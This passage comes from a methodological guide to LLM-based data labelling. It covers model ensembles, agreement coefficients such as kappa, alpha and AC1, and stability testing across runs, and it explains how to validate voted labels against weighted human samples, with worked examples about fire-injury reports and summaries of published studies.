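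Komiyama and colleagues found a small gain of this kind on the 2025 AIME, a test of 30 questions. With unlimited votes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% and a weaker model from Nvidia 73.0%. A weighted mixture of the two would score 93.3%, which is one more correct answer than GPT-OSS-20B alone. Turkmen and colleagues chose five models by how much information they added to one another. These models got 16.3% of the medical questions wrong, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

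For most labelling projects, a sensible first step is to test two or three strong models from different companies on a sample of items with human labels. If one model is clearly better, it should do the labelling alone, with a few repeated responses if those help. If the models are about equally good, one response from each is likely to remove more errors than the same number of responses from a single model.

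## Measuring how stable the labels are

Measuring the stability of labels requires no human labels, because the researcher compares one set of model answers with another. But published figures are hard to interpret, since "reliability" or "consistency" can refer to any of three comparisons:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Responses to the same item within one run | How often does the model change its answer to an identical request? |
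| Voted labels from two full runs | Would someone who repeated the whole procedure get the same dataset? |
| Labels from different prompts or models | Would another reasonable design have given the same labels? |

A good result on one comparison is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against using agreement among repeated responses to one prompt to judge whether the prompt's wording matters. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* takes agreement among its five responses per text as evidence that repeated requests produce reliable labels, but nobody repeated the full procedure to see whether the final labels would change.

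The time between runs matters too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had three LLMs divide Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". Each model did this ten times in fresh sessions, and its labels agreed across sessions with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85. A human expert who repeated the task after weeks or months had a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. Shvets treats these as two kinds of reliability because the models repeated the task with almost no delay.

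A second run on the same afternoon can't show whether a run next year would give the same labels, because the provider may have changed the model by then. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of 50 to 100 items with expert labels and relabelling them with the LLM whenever the model version, prompt or settings change.

### The agreement coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. With more than two responses per item, the researcher compares every pair. The five responses to the fire report, four "yes" and one "no", form ten pairs, of which six match. Agreement on that report is therefore 60%, although the vote share is 80%. If *r* responses to an item include *n*(*k*) for each label *k*, the formula is:

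agreement on one item = sum over *k* of *n*(*k*) × (*n*(*k*) − 1) / (*r* × (*r* − 1))

The average over all items is the observed agreement. Some of it would occur even if the labels were random, so most coefficients subtract an estimate of chance agreement:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all have this form but estimate chance agreement differently. Below, *p*(*k*) is the share of all responses that gave label *k*, and *K* is the number of labels.

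- Cohen's kappa: sum over *k* of (share of *k* in one set × share of *k* in the other)
- Fleiss' kappa: sum over *k* of *p*(*k*)²
- Gwet's AC1: sum over *k* of *p*(*k*) × (1 − *p*(*k*)), divided by (*K* − 1)

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two responses to the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between two responses drawn from the whole dataset. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if the responses match and 1 if they don't, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For ordered labels, the distance grows with the number of responses that lie between the two categories.

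| Coefficient | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two complete sets of labels, such as those from two prompts or two models |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of interchangeable responses for every item, with unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing votes, ordered labels or numbers |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels where one label is much more common, reported alongside kappa |

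*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) gives similar advice and adds AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered labels. It also suggests reporting more than one coefficient, since none is perfect.

Fleiss' kappa has to discard every item with a missing vote. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated three datasets and deleted half of the ratings at random. Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% in all three, while alpha, which uses every item with at least two ratings, was off by less than 1%. But LLM failures cluster on the hardest items, so alpha will probably be too high as well. The researcher should therefore report how many votes are missing.

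For ordered labels, a coefficient should treat "minor" against "severe" as a larger disagreement than "minor" against "moderate". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses the ordinal version of alpha because people rated the similarity of texts on a five-point scale and not everyone rated every pair. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Liu uses a simpler measure that gives partial credit for near misses, with a score of 0.8 for a one-step difference on the six-step scale. It doesn't correct for chance, so two labellers who picked steps at random would score about 0.61.

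When each response is a list of labels, the researcher can treat each label as present or absent and calculate a separate coefficient for it. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* does this for 11 labels and averages the results. The separate values are worth publishing too, because a good average can hide one unstable label.

### When "yes" is rare

Suppose two full runs label 1,000 news reports for whether a factory fire injured someone, and the voted labels compare as follows:

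| | Run B: yes | Run B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Run A: yes | 10 | 10 |
| Run A: no | 10 | 970 |

The runs agree on 98% of the reports. Each has "yes" on 2% of them, which gives:

- kappa: chance agreement = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49
- AC1: chance agreement = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, so AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98

Kappa compares the agreement between the two runs with the agreement expected by chance. If each run assigned "yes" to a random 2% of reports, they would agree 96.08% of the time. The real runs exceeded this by 1.92 percentage points, out of a possible 3.92. AC1 assumes that chance agreement arises only when a labeller guesses, and that guessing is rare when the split of labels is very uneven, so it subtracts almost nothing for chance agreement here.

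Neither number shows directly what happens to the reports of injuries. For that, the researcher needs the agreement on "yes":

agreement on "yes" = 2 × (items both runs label "yes") / ("yes" labels in run A + "yes" labels in run B)

Agreement on "yes" is 20/40 here, or 50%, while agreement on "no" is 99%. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* recommends reporting these figures separately for rare conditions, because the many matching negatives would otherwise dominate the result. Both runs find 20 injury reports, so the total stays the same, but repeating the procedure would change half of a published list of the companies.

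Some statisticians consider it a flaw in kappa that it can be low when agreement is high. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

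The evaluators had almost no agreement about which trials randomised communities. They chose "community" 4, 0 and 6 times and disagreed on 9 trials, so those ten ratings must fall on nine trials, with only one trial receiving two of them. Kappa reflects this lack of agreement, which AC1 obscures, but with so few trials rated "community" the confidence interval for kappa was too wide to be useful.

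Agreement between models can also vary by class. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), three LLMs judged how the meanings of scientific terms had changed. In one of two fields, pairs of models agreed on 59% of all terms but on only 43% of those that people had put in one class. In the other field, both figures were about 66%.

### Testing the voted label itself

Agreement among single responses doesn't show how stable the voted labels are. If each response to a report has a 0.6 chance of being "yes", two responses agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The majority of five responses is "yes" with probability 0.683, so two voted labels agree with probability 0.683² + 0.317², or 57%. In this example, voting takes five times as many requests and makes the label only slightly more repeatable.

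| Chance that a response is "yes" | Two single responses agree | Two five-vote labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 98% |

Two datasets can have the same agreement among single responses but voted labels that differ greatly in stability. If every report has a 0.8 chance of "yes", two single responses to the same report agree 68% of the time, and two labels each decided by five votes agree 89% of the time. In another dataset, the model might be equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" on 64% of the reports and always give the same answer on the rest. Single responses again agree 68% of the time, but so do the voted labels, because the majority vote on an evenly split report is also equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

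The direct test is to run the whole procedure twice on a random sample of items and compare the voted labels. A simpler version collects ten responses per item at once, splits them at random into two sets of five and compares the two votes. This measures the effect of randomness in the responses but misses any change in the model over time.

Reusing the original five responses to simulate a second vote doesn't work as well. An item with a 0.8 chance of "yes" produces five identical responses about a third of the time, and the item would then look perfectly stable in the simulation.

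### More items or more repeats

With a fixed number of requests, a researcher can test many items a few times or a few items many times. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyses this choice for questions with two answers. The self-consistency error of an item is the chance that a response differs from the model's most probable answer, so it is 0.2 if the chance of "yes" is 0.8. To estimate the average over a dataset, the researcher draws *m* items, sends each one *n* times, and averages the share of responses in the minority. Nowak proves that the expected squared error of this estimate is at most:

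1/(8*m*) + 1/(π*n*) + 1/(2*mn*)

The 1/(8*m*) term is due to the choice of items. The 1/(π*n*) term is due to bias, because a small number of responses makes the model look too consistent. If an item is really a coin flip, for example, the minority share among five responses averages 31% instead of 50%. The last term covers random variation in the responses and is usually small. For a budget of *B* requests, the bound is lowest when:

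*m* = √(π*B*/8) and *n* = √(8*B*/π)

With 1,000 requests, this means about 20 items with 50 responses each. For this number of requests, the bound guarantees only that the typical error is below about 11 percentage points. The plan is probably a poor one for most labelling projects, because the bound has to hold even if every item is a coin flip, where the bias is greatest, while most real datasets consist largely of easy items.

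For example, suppose the model always gives the same answer on 90% of the items and has a 0.6 chance of "yes" on the other 10%. The true self-consistency error is 4%, and two responses agree 95.2% of the time. The typical (root-mean-square) errors in estimating these figures from 1,000 requests are:

| Items × responses | Self-consistency error | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |
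| 200 × 5 | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.7 points | 1.0 point |

If one item in ten is difficult, about 12% of 20-item samples will contain no difficult items. A larger sample makes this less likely. Percent agreement is unbiased even with two responses per item, so additional requests are best used on more items. Testing five-vote labels takes ten responses per item, enough for two labels to compare, so 1,000 requests cover 100 items. Collecting many responses per item is useful mainly for finding out which items are close calls.

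Nowak's result assumes that the responses are independent, which fails if software reuses a saved answer.

### Intervals that resample items

A coefficient from a sample of items needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw items at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Keep all the responses to each item together, or both of its voted labels.
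2. Calculate the coefficient again, including the chance agreement.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

Drawing individual responses instead would treat five answers about one report as if they were about five different reports. In the example, 200 items with five responses each give 2,000 pairs of responses. Treating these pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points instead of the correct 1.1.

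Standard software can also give intervals that are too narrow. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that a widely used 1979 formula is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement. In a simulation, its "95%" intervals contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time. Zapf and colleagues found a similar problem with Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha, which does not keep the ratings of an item together. Its intervals had a median coverage of 60%, while resampling whole items gave coverage close to 95%.

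For the two runs on 1,000 fire reports, resampling the reports gives an interval of about 97.1% to 98.8% for agreement and 0.27 to 0.66 for kappa. The kappa interval is wide because only 30 reports received a "yes" in either run. If several reports describe the same fire, the researcher should resample fires instead of reports, as Zhu does with groups of answers to the same exam question. These intervals don't include variation from changing the prompt or the date of the run, because resampling items leaves both unchanged.

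### Fourteen models on financial news

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, offer a full framework for testing the consistency of two-label classification. It has four phases: planning the sample, collecting the responses, measuring reliability and checking validity. To choose the sample size, they adapt a formula from research on human raters:

items needed = *z*² × *C* / *E*²

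Here *E* is the margin of error, *z* depends on the confidence level, and *C* depends on the coefficient, the number of labels and the number of responses. With a margin of 0.10, five responses per item and an allowance for testing seven models, AC1 required 216 items and percent agreement required 847. The largest requirement was 1,317 items, for a coefficient that assumes every label is equally likely by chance.

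Megahed and colleagues used 1,350 articles, half positive and half negative according to a news service. Fourteen models from seven companies predicted whether each article would raise or lower the share price of the company it was about. Each model made the prediction five times per article, at temperature 0. About 2.4% of responses were invalid, such as "neutral". They calculated agreement once without these responses and once with them counted as disagreements. An article with two "positive" and three invalid responses scores 100% by the first method and 40% by the second, so it makes sense to report both.

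Most models gave the same label all five times on 88% to 98% of the articles. The least consistent, a small DeepSeek model, did so on 76%. Coefficients between models mostly exceeded 0.70. The same labels matched the news service's labels 76% to 88% of the time but predicted the next day's share price no better than chance. Megahed and colleagues point out that markets absorb public news quickly, so better labels might not have helped.

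The match with the news service is also hard to interpret, because the service labels articles by keywords in their titles and subtitles, so a model could score well by reading superficially. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored highest. The framework also never compares the voted labels from two full runs. A researcher who adopts it should add that comparison and use a random sample to estimate kappa for the actual dataset, since a balanced sample can give a very different value.

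### Why 0.8 does not certify a label

Landis and Koch's scale calls coefficients from 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. Many researchers use a similar threshold, treating a coefficient above 0.8 as proof of good labels.

Whether a model passes can depend on how common each label is. For example, a model might answer "yes" on 90% of the reports that involve an injury and 1% of the others, independently in each run. If half of the reports involve an injury, two runs agree on 90% of all reports and kappa is 0.80. If only 2% involve an injury, agreement rises to 98% but kappa falls to 0.57.

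Zhu shows a similar effect for a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank students' answers. With the grader's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only the mix of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. On a real set of answers, the coefficient was 0.522 with Claude Haiku 4.5's grades and 0.523 with error-free grades, so the value of 0.52 was not a sign of poor grading.

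The result also depends on the choice of coefficient. The two runs on 1,000 fire reports score below a threshold of 0.8 on kappa but well above it on AC1. Geijer and colleagues say that Landis and Koch's descriptions should not be applied to AC1.

Even when the coefficient is 1, many labels can be wrong, as with the model that missed every case of smoke inhalation in all five responses. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that, under its definitions, neither a judge's reliability nor its validity limits the other.

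A low value is still a useful warning that the codebook may be unclear or that many items are close calls. A stability threshold based on how the labels will be used works better than a general one. For example, someone who publishes a list of companies might require at least 90% of them to reappear in a second run.

### A reporting template

The template below covers one labelled variable. The entries are invented but use the two runs on 1,000 fire reports. The ranges are 95% intervals from resampling the reports.

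| Item to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Variable and values | Report states that the fire injured someone: "yes", or "no" for everything else |
| Items tested | 1,000 reports, drawn at random from 48,000; one report per fire |
| Procedure | Five responses per report and a simple majority; exact model version, prompt, settings and dates attached |
| Unusable responses | 31 of 10,000 over two runs; all succeeded when sent again |
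| Frequency of "yes" | 2.0% of voted labels in each run; 3.4% with the alternative prompt |
| Responses within one run | Agreement 96.2% (95.4 to 97.0); alpha 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43); agreement on "yes" 37% (29 to 44) |
| Voted labels, two runs three weeks apart | Agreement 98.0% (97.1 to 98.8); kappa 0.49 (0.27 to 0.66); agreement on "yes" 50% (29 to 67) |
| Voted labels, two prompts | Agreement 97.0% (95.9 to 98.0); kappa 0.43 (0.25 to 0.58); agreement on "yes" 44% (26 to 59) |
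| Unstable items | The 20 reports whose label changed between runs, listed by identifier |
| Accuracy | Reported separately, from a validation sample that people labelled |

For a variable with more than two values, the researcher should report the agreement on each value and a table of how often each value changed to each other value between runs. If most changes are between "not stated" and "cannot tell", for instance, the codebook probably needs a clearer rule for separating them.

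## Checking the labels against human judgment

A model can give the same wrong label every time, so people have to label a validation sample themselves, and the researcher compares their labels with the voted ones. Checking only the doubtful items, or showing readers the model's labels and asking for corrections, takes less time but hides errors.

### Drawing the sample

The invented project behind the reporting template had 48,000 news reports, and the majority vote labelled 2% of them "yes" for an injury. A random sample of 440 reports would contain only about nine of these, too few to estimate how often "yes" is right. If another 7% of the reports were voted "no" with at least one dissenting vote, the sample would contain about 31 of those. The researcher should keep this random sample and add randomly chosen reports from the two small groups until, in this example, it contains 200 from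 each. The sample should exclude any reports the researcher used to write the codebook or the prompt, because the model will probably do unusually well on them.

Each report then gets a weight, which is the size of its group divided by the number of reports read from it. Suppose the readers find these errors:

| Group | Reports in dataset | Reports read | Weight | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in dataset |
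|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted "yes" | 960 | 200 | 4.8 | 50 | 240 |
| Voted "no", split vote | 3,360 | 200 | 16.8 | 20 | 336 |
| Voted "no", unanimous | 43,680 | 400 | 109.2 | 2 | 218 |

Only 1.7% of the voted labels are wrong, but the labels are much less accurate for reports of injuries. Precision, the share of "yes" labels that are correct, is 75%. Recall, the share of real injury reports that the labels find, is 720 / (720 + 336 + 218), or 57%. Without the weights, the calculated recall would be 150/172, or 87%. The researcher should therefore report weighted errors for each label separately. With more than two labels, a table of voted labels against readers' labels shows which labels the model confuses.

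The usual formula for the number of items to read is:

items needed = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *E* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a quarter of the "yes" labels are wrong, checking 200 "yes" labels gives a margin of 6 percentage points, and checking 800 gives a margin of 3. The calculation applies separately to each group for which the researcher wants an error rate.

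The formula works badly when errors are rare. By the exact binomial method, two errors in 400 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.06% to 1.8%, or between 26 and about 780 missed injuries among the unanimous "no" reports. That uncertainty alone puts recall anywhere from 39% to 67%. So if the researcher has time to read more reports, most should come from this group. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 100 would probably contain no errors, and the researcher would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

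The number of items that people need to label hardly depends on the size of the full dataset. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had six LLMs label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for five kinds of harmful content, and crowd workers label a random 1,000 of them. They justify this number with earlier simulations in which 1% of a dataset was enough if the coders' reliability was above 0.7. A thousand posts is a good sample, but 1% of a dataset of 5,000 would be only 50 posts, which is too few. The workers' reliability was also below 0.7, with an average alpha of 0.62 even for the best sets of labels.

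Wang and colleagues gave the workers the same definitions as the models and showed them nearly the same view of each post, which makes the comparison fair. Against the workers' labels, recall ranged from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation. Recall needs to be read alongside precision, because a model that labelled every post as speculation would have a recall of 1 for that label.

### Why split votes are not enough

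Many projects have people review only the items with split votes. In the example, reviewing all 3,360 split "no" reports would find 336 missed injuries but miss another 218, with no sign that those 218 exist. A high vote share is only weak evidence that a label is correct, and for some models it isn't even good evidence that the item is easy.

Nakamura and colleagues had seven open-weight models label each text from their 14 studies ten times at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts on which attentive human coders disagreed, and on 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%. A researcher who used Gemma and reviewed only the texts with split votes would have missed 98% of those on which the coders disagreed.

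Disagreement between different models is more informative. Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists for two of the studies and had them label 20 texts from each, the 10 on which a panel of ten LLMs agreed most and the 10 on which it agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend sending people the texts on which models disagree, to find gaps in the codebook. This is a good use of readers' time before the main run, but it doesn't give the error rate of the whole dataset, because the texts were chosen for being difficult.

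### What happens when readers see the model's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggested labels influence the people who review them. They had crowd workers apply a codebook of 20 labels to 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, with five workers per quote. Some workers saw only the quote. Others also saw GPT-4's labels, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The full experiment, which included a second model and a second set of conversations, involved 410 workers.

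By majority vote, unaided workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. Workers who saw those labels as suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the format. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce the effect. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data was applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them, which would change any account of what motivated the speakers.

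Schroeder and colleagues then scored Llama 3.1 70B against three sets of reference labels. They used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Labels treated as correct | Llama's average F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority of unaided workers | 0.44 |
| GPT-4's labels | 0.62 |
| Majority of workers who saw Llama's suggestions | 0.79 |

Every row uses the same Llama labels. The rise from 0.44 to 0.62 means that Llama's labels match GPT-4's more closely than they match the workers', which may partly reflect errors that the two models share. The rise to 0.79 comes from people adopting Llama's answers.

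Some of those adopted answers may have been improvements. The task was subjective, unaided workers agreed with one another only poorly to moderately, and a suggestion can remind a tired person of a label they overlooked. The experiment can't separate such corrections from deference. Experts might also resist bad suggestions better than crowd workers did. But a validation study can't measure the model's errors if the model has influenced the labels it is checked against. Readers should therefore see only the text and the codebook, not the model's label, vote share, reasoning or quoted passages.

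### Two readers and their disagreements

At least two people should label each item independently, because with only one, the researcher can't tell that person's mistakes from the model's. Agreement should be measured on the labels they gave before any discussion. It means little if they saw the same suggestions. In Schroeder's experiment, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when the workers had no help, compared with 38% when the form highlighted those labels.

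The readers can then discuss the items they disagree on, and a third person can decide any that remain unresolved. It's worth keeping the original labels and marking items for which the codebook allows more than one answer. If a disagreement leads to a new rule in the codebook, the model has to label the data again under that rule, and the researcher needs a fresh sample to check the new labels.

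Accuracy is also more informative when the researcher reports it separately for items on which the readers initially agreed and items on which they didn't. In the seven studies where Nakamura's coders were more reliable, the LLMs matched a coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed with each other, and on 66% when they didn't. In the seven studies where the coders were less reliable, the figures were 81% and 65%. A good part of the apparent model error therefore comes from texts that people also find hard to label.

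With three or more human coders, a majority vote can set the reference label, and this raises agreement. The average alpha between one LLM and one coder rose by 0.08 when the coder was replaced with the majority of all three coders, and by 0.07 when the LLM was replaced with the majority of the LLMs. Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these similar gains that part of the disagreement comes from the habits of individual annotators, whether human or LLM, and that voting removes this part.

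They also warn that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a majority can override a minority reading that is just as defensible. Suppose the codebook doesn't mention smoke inhalation, and two of the three coders and most of the LLMs don't count it as an injury. Both majorities then label the fire report "no" and agree, even though the outvoted coder may have understood the question as the researcher meant it.

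### Four errors in 100 forecasting questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used voting to label events instead of documents. They had 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, such as whether New Zealand would formally recognise the State of Palestine. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and decided how each question turned out. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where the three were not unanimous. The system labelled 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled 5 as having no valid answer.

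An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, which took 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and the system had answered two questions that it should have annulled.

Four errors in 100 make 4%, but Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%. They use a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes before seeing the data. Their prior, called Beta(1, 1), treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 4 errors and 96 correct labels, it becomes Beta(5, 97), and the average of that distribution is the estimate:

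estimated error rate = (errors + 1) / (items checked + 2) = 5/102 = 4.9%

The prior has the same effect as adding one wrong and one correct label to the sample. This matters little with 100 items but a lot with 10, where a perfect result would give an estimated error rate of 1/12, or 8.3%.

Given the prior and the sample, there is a 95% probability that the system's error rate is between 1.6% and 9.8%, or 24 to 147 wrong labels among the 1,499. The exact binomial method, which needs no prior, gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 9.9%, so the choice of method makes little difference. The first interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It assumes that the expert was always right, although this was one person working with AI assistance, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of questions or other models.

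A sample of 100 is also too small to give useful error rates for each label. About 29 of the questions would have had the label "yes", and one error among 29 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from nearly zero to 18%.

The system did worse at annulling questions. The expert judged that 3 of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the system had annulled one of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions should be annulled, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. Even the low end would be 16 questions, while the system annulled 5. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled nothing. But Opus was given only the questions on which the three Gemini agents disagreed, so it could not annul a question with no valid answer if all three gave the same answer.

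The Gemini agents also failed on a question about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-linked names to its list. The answer was in a database that the agents had trouble querying, and a lack of search results doesn't show that nothing happened. More votes from agents with the same search tool would not have helped. Whoever checks labels about events should therefore consult the original source if there is one, not just the pages the model found.

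### When the human label is the wrong one

Human reference labels contain errors too, and a model that labels those examples correctly is marked wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined 160 examples from each of four public datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They combined the answers of four LLMs, each given four prompts. When the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either one, and then discussed their disagreements.

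| Dataset | LLMs disagreed with the original label | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These are high error rates for datasets that people use as answer keys. On three of the four datasets, however, the original label was upheld in most disputes. The models' confidence helped to identify the human errors, which made up more than two thirds of the disputed labels when confidence was above 95%.

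Nahum and colleagues report that the LLMs performed up to 15% better on the corrected labels. They rechecked only the disagreements, so corrections could turn model errors into successes but not the reverse. Suppose a model matches the reference on 900 of 1,000 reports, and experts side with it on 40 of the other 100. Its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. But if the model and the reference are both wrong on 3% of the 900 matches, its true accuracy is 91.3%. A fair recheck therefore includes a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that the experts can't tell them apart.

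In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) took a majority vote over five responses from Llama 3.1 8B to fill in 61 fields from German notes on prostate cancer patients. They compared the results with a research database that hospital nurses and physicians had filled in during routine work. A medical physicist verified the database entries for the ten patients in the test set and found that about 7.5% needed correcting. The model matched 83.8% of the values in the test set. Without the physicist's corrections, some of the model's correct answers would have been counted as errors.

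The same study also shows how easily a model can get too much credit. In the development data, the model supplied a date for 24 patients' baseline ECOG score (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life) where the database had none. Nachbar and colleagues checked the notes and found a date for 23 of them. According to their table, the model's date was correct for only 14 of the 23, although they describe all 23 as entries that the staff had missed and the model had found. One of the wrong dates was 1 January 1901, apparently the placeholder for a missing date. When a reference field is empty, the model's answer therefore still needs to be checked against the document.

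### Can the model take a reader's place?

An error rate doesn't settle whether a model is good enough to replace human annotators, since they make errors as well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the model with each annotator in turn. It needs at least three people who label the same random items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For a project that uses voting, the voted label should be the model's entry. The test then works as follows:

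1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Calculate the fraction of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the fraction on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both fractions.
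3. Use a one-sided *t*-test to check whether the model's fraction is greater than the person's fraction minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the *p*-values for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. With three annotators, it sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The model beats the annotators up to the last *p*-value that is below its threshold.
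5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For each item, let *d* be 1 if only the person did at least as well as the other, −1 if only the model did, and 0 for a tie. If *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation of *d*, the test statistic is:

*t* = (average of *d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

Suppose that on 100 fire reports, the model does better than reader A on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The average of *d* is then 0.04, and *s* is 0.45. With ε at 0.2, *t* is −3.6 and *p* is about 0.0003, so the model beats reader A. With ε at 0.1, *t* is −1.3 and *p* is about 0.09, so the model doesn't beat reader A.

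The allowance, ε, can therefore decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, on the grounds that experts cost more. In their experiments with ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Anyone who uses the test should fix ε before seeing the results, and ideally report the outcome for a second value too.

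Rare labels are a bigger problem. Suppose that 2 of the 100 reports state an injury, all three readers label every report correctly, and the model always answers "no". It ties with each reader on 98 reports and loses on 2, so it passes easily even with ε at 0.1, though it found neither injury. Something similar happened in the experiments, where experts gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, was the only one to pass on this aspect. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to rare labels, which suits a question like the fire injuries.

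Many projects don't have three people who can all label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test resamples the items many times, draws a few human labels for each item, and replaces one of them at random with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.6, alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the resamples.

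Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so the model that always answers "no" would fail. Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of 201 combinations. This rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt, but choosing the best of several prompts on the test items overstates their performance. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgment for a model to preserve.

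Both tests check whether the model is as good as one more annotator from the same group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' majority label. If most of the annotators misread the codebook, a model has to reproduce their errors to get a perfect score. Passing also doesn't show how many injuries the labels miss, so researchers still need the error rates for each label.

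### Turning labels back into text

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen (2026) proposes a way to check labels without human labels. If a label captures what a text is about, an LLM should be able to write a similar text from the label. The researcher labels a passage, has a model generate many new passages from that label, and measures how close they are in meaning to the original using cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts. To decide what counts as close enough, the researcher also measures how similar the generated passages are to one another. The label fails if nearly every generated passage is more similar to the others than the original is.

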